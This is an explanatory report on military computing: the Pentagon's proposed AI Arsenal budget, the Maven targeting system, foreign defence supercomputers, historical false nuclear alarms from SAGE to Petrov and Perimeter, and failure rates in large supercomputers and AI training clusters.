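The confusion arises because two different budget figures share the name "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Pentagon's overview uses it for the full $46 billion, but it is also the name of a procurement line for only $4.2 billion at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks and data centres. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covered only the smaller line and noted that the procurement summary did not name the agency that would spend the money, though the overview does.

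VOI's Indonesian report *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* relied on the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RIA Novosti for the $46 billion figure. They are poor sources on the Pentagon, but their total matches the official one. VOI also reported that DISA would spend the $4.2 billion on equipment such as modular data centres, power supplies for racks of computers, cabling and encryption devices. The $12.3 billion would go towards strengthening buildings, improving cooling and bringing facilities up to the SCIF standard.

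Two smaller discrepancies remain. Federal Budget IQ gives $12.4 billion for DISA's operations and maintenance, probably because it includes about $85 million for repairs to the agency's buildings. DefenseScoop describes a new National Security Investment Fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the budget book lists the fund as a separate $1 billion on the same line. This brings the line's total request from the same source of funding to $30.5 billion.

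The $46 billion also leaves out much of the military's AI. In the same part of the request, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $2.4 billion for a largely classified item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $500 million for projects such as AI-written intelligence reports. These may use a lot of computing power, but the public documents don't show how much.

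### Requested, approved and built

The whole $46 billion depended on a bill that Congress had not passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion for 2027 in discretionary funding, which Congress provides through its regular annual defence bills. It requested another $350 billion in mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. All the money for the AI Arsenal and Sovereign AI Infrastructure was in the reconciliation request.

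Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said the mandatory request was for things that were "kind of a one-time plus up" and gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. One-time funding makes some sense for a building, but less for GPUs, which need replacing.

The request soon met resistance, including from the President's own party. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials in April that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or an emergency bill. The House defence policy bill of 26 May left out the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Defence officials said they were prepared to change their plans if the money did not come.

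In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that senators in charge of spending were also casting doubt on another reconciliation bill for defence. The House Appropriations Committee approved a regular defence bill of $1.1 trillion by 34 votes to 27. According to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, the committee called using reconciliation for major purchases "risky and uncoordinated". President Trump urged Republicans to pass the $350 billion immediately.

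In June, the White House sent Congress a separate emergency request for $87.6 billion, mainly because of the war with Iran. This request could not have replaced the missing AI money. Lackey (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no explanation of what it would buy. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military and would benefit from more spending, but the gap he identifies is real. Commands mostly buy such software with money from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, so they could end up with new data centres and too little money for the programs to run in them.

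The $350 billion bill showed no sign of becoming law in published accounts, which run to the summer of 2026. Without it or a replacement, the Pentagon has no approved money for any part of the $46 billion, so in December 2026 the AI Arsenal is best described as a proposal.

DISA does have a much smaller project under contract, worth about 2% of the $46 billion. In November 2025, it gave Hewlett Packard Enterprise a $931 million agreement to modernise its data centres, according to the Department of War's *DISA awards $931 million other transaction agreement for data center modernization* (2025). An agreement like this also shows only what DISA has arranged to buy, not how much new computing power is already running.

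The Pentagon has run supercomputers at Army, Navy and Air Force centres for decades. Its scientists and engineers use them to simulate things such as the flow of air over an aircraft or the effect of a blast on a vehicle. The nuclear laboratories have the most powerful US machines for defence work, including El Capitan, and are due to add Mission and Vision.

### Renting models and data centres

While Congress argues over the AI Arsenal, the armed forces already get much of their AI from companies. In May 2026, the Pentagon agreed with several companies, not including Anthropic, to run their AI models on its classified networks.

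A company trains its model in its own data centre. Staff can then copy the model's files onto servers inside a classified network and run it there, so users' questions and the model's answers need not leave the network. The Pentagon needs only enough GPUs to run the model, even though training it cost a great deal. But staff must copy in each new version and put it through security checks again, so users of a classified network may have an older model than the public does. The House defence policy bill calls for a framework to speed up these checks.

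Armed forces can also use servers owned by companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, worth up to $9 billion, which covers secret and top secret work. Their classified clouds are physically separate from those for ordinary customers. The $9 billion is a limit on what the Pentagon may order, so it doesn't measure the Pentagon's computing power.

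The Army can also attract private money by leasing land on its bases to companies for data centres. The developer pays for the building, and the Army receives rent in cash or in services such as electricity or computing. But such a data centre may mostly serve commercial customers, so its full capacity shouldn't count as military computing power unless the lease reserves it for the Army.

GenAI.mil is the AI platform that most US military staff are likely to encounter. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini, to give its roughly three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. They can use it to draft documents, summarise reports and analyse images. It was initially for unclassified work, including material that is sensitive but not secret. Most of this is office work, and a mistake in a summary will usually do little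 harm, but it could do more if the summary goes into a plan and nobody checks the original report.

The Pentagon has also requested over $2 billion to spend in 2027 on software licences and engineering support for command and control, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. It aims to replace a patchwork of systems at the combatant commands with one that connects sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services and with allies.

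### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Maven Smart System is the best-known example of how commanders use this computing power. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video, because the armed forces were recording far more than analysts could watch. Palantir, an American data software company, supplies the present system under a contract whose ceiling the Pentagon raised to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

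Maven collects data from many sources, including satellite and drone images, radar and reports of where friendly units are. Image-recognition models mark anything that looks like, say, a missile launcher. The software then looks for other reports from the same place and time, and puts the results on a map that analysts and commanders share.

An analyst who thinks a mark is a real target can nominate it. Maven then opens a file with the location and evidence, compares the aircraft, missiles or guns that could reach the target in time, and suggests one based on factors such as distance and available ammunition. Staff must still check the proposal against the law and the operation's rules, including whether civilians are nearby. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. Maven analyzes and recommends but does not fire the weapon.

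Combining sensors can make a very large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. An image model finds 95% of the launchers, and wrongly marks 2% of the other vehicles:

- launchers marked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- other vehicles marked: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Only about a third of the marked vehicles are launchers, even though the model is right about 98% of the time. Suppose a second sensor, perhaps a radio receiver, confirms 90% of the real launchers and 5% of the vehicles marked by mistake. About 86 launchers and 10 other vehicles would remain marked, so roughly 90% of the remaining marks would be correct. No team of analysts could check 10,000 vehicles by eye every hour. Careful automated analysis could protect civilians as well as speed up strikes.

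The calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. If the 198 vehicles include decoys that look like launchers and also transmit like launchers, the second sensor will confirm many of them. Agreement between sensors would then make a false target look more convincing. The commander can see five reports supporting a target, all based on the same deception.

Maven's demand for computing power also differs from a weapons laboratory's. Training the image models takes a large cluster for a limited time. Running them takes less computing power per image, but images arrive constantly, and a result is useless if it comes after the launcher has moved. A commander would often be better off with a modest computer nearby than with a share of a huge one on another continent. This is the best argument for the regional centres and containers in the AI Arsenal plan.

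### China, France and Russia

Outside the United States, the public evidence is much weaker. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is part of the armed forces, has designed some of the world's fastest computers. Its Tianhe-1A ranked first in the official list in 2010, at 2.57 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 petaflops in 2013 and topped six lists in a row.

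Both machines went to national computing centres, in Tianjin and Guangzhou, that also serve universities and companies, so only part of their capacity should be counted as military. The share that the armed forces use is unknown.

China then largely withdrew from the ranking. It had 228 systems on the list in November 2019 and only 47 in June 2025. The Chinese government has not fully explained why. Many specialists think that owners stopped submitting their best machines to avoid attracting US export restrictions. They also believe that NUDT's next machine, Tianhe-3, passed one exaflop around 2021, but it has no official result. China listed a top machine again in 2026, LineShine, but we can't tell from this how many others it has.

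Global Times's figure of 2,592 exaflops for China's "intelligent computing" covers the whole country, so it doesn't show the military share either. Estimating that share requires guessing both how much computing power the armed forces own and how much they could take over in a war. The second amount could be far larger, in both China and the United States.

France has been more open about one machine. In October 2024, its defence ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange to supply a classified supercomputer for AI. The ministry planned to have it running in 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris, with no connection to the internet. It said the machine would be the most powerful classified computer for AI in Europe. Outsiders can't check this claim because other countries do not publish test results for their classified machines.

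The French machine is meant to let the armed forces train AI on secret data without handing that data to a foreign cloud company. Owning the computer gives France control over who uses it and for what. But the hardware supplier is American, so France still depends on another country for parts and for the next machine.

Russia's best-known military computer is at the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which opened in December 2014. Officers there monitor the armed forces around the clock, and the building includes a command centre for Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Russian state media have reported that the computer runs at 16 petaflops and can store 236 petabytes of data. A measured speed of 16 petaflops would have placed it among the ten fastest in the world when the centre opened, but Russia never entered it in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, so its speed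 is unconfirmed.

If that claim is accurate, El Capitan is more than 100 times as fast as the machine in Moscow, but the Moscow machine is much closer to the officers who command nuclear forces. It is unknown how much its output influences their decisions.

### One large pool or many small ones

The Pentagon's case for centralising its computing power is partly a matter of simple statistics. Suppose ten commands each need 100 GPUs on an average day, but demand varies, with a standard deviation of 50. If each command buys enough for two standard deviations above its average, it needs 200, which makes 2,000 in all. If their busy days are unrelated, some will be quiet when others are busy, and a shared pool can offer the same margin with fewer GPUs:

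10 × 100 + 2 × 50 × √10 ≈ 1,316

That saves about a third. A large buyer can also get better prices and perhaps a better place in the queue for scarce parts. A few secure data centres are easier to guard and inspect than hundreds of server rooms, many of them run by staff who also have other duties.

But the calculation depends on the commands' busy days being unrelated. In a major war, all ten commands could need their 200 GPUs on the same day, and the pool would be a third too small. The saving is reliable for training and office work, which can wait, but much less so for warning and targeting. Commands that need those in a crisis should have some capacity reserved for them.

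A large data centre is also an obvious target, and an attacker can stop its computers by cutting off their electricity or cooling. The AI Arsenal plan reduces this risk by using hardened buildings and several sites, but it does less about faults that all the sites share.

If four sites are each out of action 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four will be down together only 0.000001% of the time. But if they run the same software, and a fault in it disables all four 0.01% of the time, losing everything becomes 10,000 times as likely. A fifth site with the same software would hardly help. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

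A shared AI model creates a similar problem, but its failures are harder to notice than a data centre outage. If the model misidentifies a new type of decoy, it can keep giving every command the same wrong answer, and officers won't discover the error by comparing results. Using a different model in some commands would cost more and lose some of the benefits of buying together, but it would give them a chance to spot the error.

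Centralising also gives a great deal of power to whoever allocates the computing time. Today, an office with its own cluster can run a project that the rest of the Pentagon thinks is a waste of time, or test a model that another office has already approved. With a single pool, it would have to request time for this work. If the AI Arsenal serves the whole federal government, as the Pentagon official suggested, civilian agencies could have to do the same. In a crisis, the armed forces would have a strong claim to go first, and the agencies would need to know in advance which of their systems would have to stop.

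## What happened when earlier warning and command computers failed?

In the 1950s, the United States put computers between its radars and the people who could order an attack. The first such network, SAGE, tracked bombers. Later systems warned of missiles, which left minutes rather than hours to catch a mistake. At least five times between 1960 and 1983, one of these systems falsely reported an attack.

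### SAGE and its operators

On 3 September 1949, a US weather aircraft landed in Alaska with radioactive dust on its filter papers. The dust came from the first Soviet nuclear test, so the Air Force had to plan for bombers carrying atomic weapons. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), begins its history of the project with that flight.

SAGE eventually linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. Each site's computer had about 60,000 vacuum tubes, drew three megawatts of electricity and took more than 100 people to operate, according to *History of Computing #1* from Dr. Dobb's. Radars sent their readings to the computer over telephone lines. It combined them with flight plans and weather reports and showed each aircraft as a moving mark on the operators' screens. Operators could point a light gun at a mark to get more information about it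 or give it an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

Other operators chose which fighter to send. The computer then worked out a course to the intruder and guided the fighter along it. SAGE could also direct Bomarc and Nike missiles, some of which had nuclear warheads.

The computer did the arithmetic that people had been too slow to do, while people decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to attack. They relied on the computer's display, but a bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic, so a pilot usually had time to fly up and check a doubtful mark.

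SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Computer History*. Dr. Dobb's describes the total as still classified, but common estimates start at about $8 billion in the prices of the time, compared with roughly $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. SAGE never faced a Soviet raid, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. By the time it was fully operational, in 1963, the main threat had shifted to ballistic missiles, which reach the United States from Soviet territory in about half an hour and which no pilot can fly up to inspect.

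The short flight time also gave governments a reason to act before an attack landed, because missiles in silos and bombers on runways might not survive it. Launching on warning means firing missiles after sensors have reported an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. In *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, Wainstein quotes a 1960 Pentagon study that estimated the president would have between zero and about 25 minutes to decide. The upper figure assumed that every part of the warning system worked perfectly.

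### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

To gain those minutes, the Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Its first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, raised its first major false alarm only days after it began operating.

The station swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer would use the two crossings to predict where the missile would land. On 5 October 1960, the moon rose through the lower fan and sent back strong echoes. At NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that warns of attacks on North America, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time.

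Radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.03 seconds, but the echo from the moon took about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the computer could wrongly treat the late echo as a quick return from a more recent pulse.

The computer didn't predict any points of impact, though, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one, far too slow for a missile. A declassified study published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, also judged the alarm false.

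Popular accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, and a television re-creation that Time reviewed showed officers considering advising Washington to retaliate. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9% and notes that accounts differ on whether the staff were calm or close to panic. The official histories mention no panic, though the Air Force had little reason to dwell on it.

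Wright also describes US missiles as ready to launch within minutes, but this was barely true in October 1960. SAC had only a handful of Atlas missiles then, and crews had to fuel them before launch. Most of its nuclear weapons were on bombers, which it could recall.

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles near the radar and some of the maintenance equipment set off alarms. Satellites and their debris did so next, until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. The engineers found each problem only after it had caused a false alarm.

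### How often is an alarm real?

Even if Wright's 99.9% figure is correct, it may mean less than it seems to, because a warning system can be right on 99.9% of days while almost all of its alarms are false.

Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects every real attack. (These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack.) Over 100,000 days, one would expect one real alarm and about 100 false ones:

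share of alarms that are real = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

An officer who sees an alarm should therefore think it is probably false. But she can't ignore it, because a 1% chance of attack is about a thousand times the chance on an ordinary day.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Situation | Chance of attack per day | Chance of false alarm per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
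| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Ordinary day, two sensors must agree | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

In a crisis, officers have good reason to take the same alarm more seriously, even though the equipment is no more reliable. As in the search for missile launchers, a second sensor helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. The US warning system used this principle, with satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine and ground radars to detect the missile itself.

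The real system produced many doubtful signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, counts 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Four alarms between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is about one every 137 days, roughly seven times the false-alarm rate in the example. No alarm had ever led to the third level of conference, which brings in the president.

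One of the four concerned real missiles. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

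On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wondered that night what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

### An exercise on the live screens, November 1979

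Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the Pentagon's command centre showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The missiles were part of a simulation that programmers had written to look like a real all-out attack.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was using its 427M computers, which also processed live warnings, to test software that simulated a Soviet attack. Somehow the simulated attack crossed into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce exactly how. Newspapers had reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

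Ten fighters took off, as did the flying command post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but the Archive's account of that morning lists only the fighters and the command post.

The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches, after six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD's staff later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. (The heading of a later National Security Archive posting has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which contradicts this and may be a slip for the opposite.)

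Hart also asked why NORAD had tested software on the live system. The staff said they had recognised the problem earlier and asked for a separate test computer, but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million to set up a test facility outside the mountain that housed the live computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top US leaders had not heard of the alarm at the time. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He told the department that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by complacency about them.

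### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, the screen at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff could see no missiles.

SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers still on the ground would not survive an attack. When SAC's screen cleared, the crews shut the engines down. The screen then showed land-based missiles on their way, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

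The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for sending. NORAD sent test messages to the other command posts around the clock to check that the lines were working. Each was formatted like a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip apparently failed and randomly changed some of the zeros to twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200.

Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data was wrong. Screens at different posts disagreed, and the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce. Most importantly, the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD, and the direct data showed no sign of an attack.

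The military response continued after the alarm ended. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also started other preparations, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD ran its system again in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. GAO lists this alarm as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, says it stayed below that level.

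The most famous story about these alarms may also date from June. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

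The published records don't establish the date of the call. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the Archive also dates the call to that month. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better, and changing zeros to twos could produce the figure of 2,200 missiles, but not 250.

Engineers concluded that the chip was the cause, but that explanation is not quite complete. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this.

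GAO put more weight on the lack of checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's staff couldn't see what their system was sending to the other posts. Afterwards, NORAD installed a screen that showed the outgoing messages, added programs to compare each message with its source, and stopped using attack warnings to test the lines. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the bombers.

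The 427M system had much larger problems than one chip. It had 84 computers with more than 10 million software instructions, and its planned completion had slipped from 1976 to 1981. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity, and it spent nearly $3 million a year making the standard software do a job it was not suited for.

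Hart and Goldwater thought slow purchasing rules were part of the trouble and wanted an exemption for warning computers. GAO disagreed, blaming the delays on divided management and the choice of computers, and the false alarms on faulty procedures and missing software checks. NORAD's experience with standard computers shows the risk of trying to save money by making very different commands share one design.

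### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Officers could check the known American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 against working sensors, but the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from the sensor itself.

US-Soviet relations were very bad that autumn. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. A secret 1990 US report, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations "on a hair trigger".

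On 26 September, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites raised the alarm, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the control centre near Moscow that received their data. He later said the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, gave the alert its highest reliability rating, and then reported four more launches. The usual explanation is that the satellite, the sun and high clouds had lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like the heat of rocket engines.

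Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. He said later that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. The radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because they can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. He also admitted that he wasn't sure the alarm was false until the minutes passed and nothing arrived.

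Petrov had no authority to fire Soviet missiles, though retellings often say he refused to. His decision was about what to report. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors and the political leadership would still have had to decide how to respond, and the radars might have shown nothing a few minutes later. But during those minutes they would have had a report of a confirmed attack, at a time when many of them thought one was possible. The story rests mainly on what Petrov and a few other officers said after the Soviet Union collapsed, because the official records are not public.

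### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared the opposite failure, in which an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and in the 1980s they adopted Perimeter to address it.

No official description is public. The outline below combines the National Security Archive's account with what former Soviet officers told David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and other writers:

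1. In a crisis, the leadership or General Staff switches the system on.
2. Equipment checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for working communications with the leadership.
3. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

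The second step was automatic, as was most of what followed the launch of the command rockets. People were still involved in the first step and in the bunker. It is unclear how free the bunker crew were to refuse. Officers who believed their country had been destroyed, and who had orders to launch in that situation, might have treated the decision as a formality. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Even so, Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, was uneasy about giving launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

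The best defence of Perimeter came from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on launch control. Without such a system, a leader who sees a missile warning may believe he has to fire within minutes or lose the chance. With Perimeter, he can switch it on and wait. The country will retaliate if the warning is real, even after his death, but if it is false, no bombs go off and Perimeter does not launch.

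That argument is serious because Perimeter replaces a decision based on radar or satellite warnings, which are probably false on an ordinary day, with one based on actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake. But it only works if the leader trusts the system enough to wait. It also adds a new danger, because an accidental nuclear explosion and a breakdown in communications might together look like a destroyed government. And because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could not deter an American attack, even if it made Soviet leaders more willing to wait.

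American commanders had worried about the same problem. The 1960 study that Wainstein quotes estimated that about 35 Soviet missiles would have a better than 90% chance of destroying the entire higher command of US nuclear forces. That year, the Joint Chiefs proposed that political and military leaders agree on a response in advance. Lower-level commanders would have equipment that showed nuclear explosions, and would carry out the agreed response once the attack reached a set point. The Chiefs thought this would restrain the Soviet Union. Wainstein objects that their recommendations did not provide for political control over the decision. Blair later made much the same complaint about Perimeter.

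### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater had no doubt that the American safeguards worked. In their view, the June 1980 alarms did not bring the country anywhere near nuclear war, because only trained people could order any action and those people judged the data correctly. They thought SAC took a sensible and easily reversed precaution when it started its bombers' engines. The same staff sorted out doubtful signals every week, and no false alarm had ever led to a conference with the president.

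The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the Archive summarises. He argued that similar alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems occasionally produce however carefully people run them. By blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking what was wrong with how they had designed and run the system.

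Events between November 1979 and June 1980 support Sagan's point about learning. In March 1980, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November incident. The safeguards may well have prevented another stray exercise, but less than three months later a different fault in NORAD's equipment set off a false alarm. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". That is a vaguer claim than being close to nuclear war, but it implies that the system had not worked properly.

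The June alarms are nevertheless good evidence for Hart and Goldwater's view. The fault produced nonsense, it occurred downstream of the sensors, and every command post had a separate source of data. The November alarm is weaker evidence, because the picture made sense and appeared in all the main command posts at once, although checking the sensors directly still worked. In 1983, there was no second sensor to consult in time, so the outcome depended much more on who was on duty. The Soviet Union had put an officer there to judge the data, but nothing in the system's design ensured that he would be as sceptical as Petrov was.

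Five alarms are also too few to show that the safeguards were reliable. If each of the five (one each in 1960, 1979 and 1983, and two in June 1980) had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would still be 0.9^5, or 59%. The true risk may have been far lower, but five alarms without a war can't rule out a risk as high as one in ten per alarm.

Neither side's safeguards covered the further danger that one side's alert could trigger the other's. When SAC started its engines, Soviet warning officers might have noticed and raised their own alert, which SAC might then have detected. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether this could set off a chain reaction, an official would not promise that it couldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do".

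There was "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data was false, and Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Officers who have seen many false alarms may be slow to believe a true one, so making them more sceptical reduces the risk that they act on a false alarm but increases the risk that they dismiss a real attack.

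Brown told Carter that there would be more false alerts and that the country must "continue to place our confidence in the human element". That confidence was reasonable in June 1980 because the officers had satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

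## Why can a large computing system behave in ways its builders did not expect?

NORAD's engineers had not planned for a chip that could turn zeros into twos. The fault was ordinary, but it occurred in a part of the system whose output no program checked.

A larger system has more parts that can fail, its software runs under conditions that nobody tested, and its requirements leave things out. Parts that each work correctly can also cause problems when they interact. Trained AI models are also hard to predict because nobody has written down what they should do in every case.

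### A failure every four hours

Suppose that each node of a supercomputer fails once in five years on average, or once in about 43,800 hours. That would be respectable for an office computer. In a machine with 11,000 nodes, roughly the size of El Capitan, the average time until some node fails is:

43,800 / 11,000 ≈ 4 hours

If failures are random and unrelated, and occur every four hours on average, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/4). For a full day, that is about 1 in 400. A week-long simulation would practically never finish if it had to start again after each failure.

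Engineers deal with this by checkpointing. Every so often, the nodes pause and save the state of the calculation. After a failure, the operators replace the broken node, load the last saved copy and repeat only the work done since then. Saving very often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely wastes time on repeated work. John Young published a rule of thumb for the best compromise in 1974:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

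If saving takes five minutes and a node fails every 240 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 49 minutes. The machine then spends about a tenth of its time saving and another tenth repeating lost work. With ten times as many nodes and the same saving time, it would lose about half its time, not counting restarts.

Training an AI model has the same weakness. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so one failed GPU or communication error can stop the whole job, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. That is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, so five years is a realistic assumption.

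Meta's engineers have since published figures for larger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the job would be interrupted about every 2.6 hours.

| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Useful training time |
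|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3 hours | over 90% |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| All GPUs in step | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| GPUs in separate groups | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

Engineers have become much better at recovering from failures. Meta spent 56% of the training time of an older model, OPT-175B, dealing with them, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites. But the usual method, restarting, works poorly at 100,000 GPUs. A failure occurs every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to ten, which can leave only eight minutes for training.

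The 18-minute figure is rough. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the rate on 32,000 GPUs would suggest a failure about every 50 minutes. But the figure is fairly close to a calculation cited in *MCCL* (2026), which found that failing network links alone would stop a cluster of this size in under half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

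Meta's solution was to divide the GPUs into groups of thousands, each with its own copy of the model. The groups train on different data and regularly combine their results. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. To recover, that group copies the current state of the model from the others and contributes zeros for the step it missed. This cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. The engineers measured the delay on 98,000 GPUs but used only 256 to test the effect on the model's quality.

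### Wrong answers without an alarm

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong number and the machine keeps running without reporting an error. After a crash, operators at least know that something is wrong, and usually roughly where.

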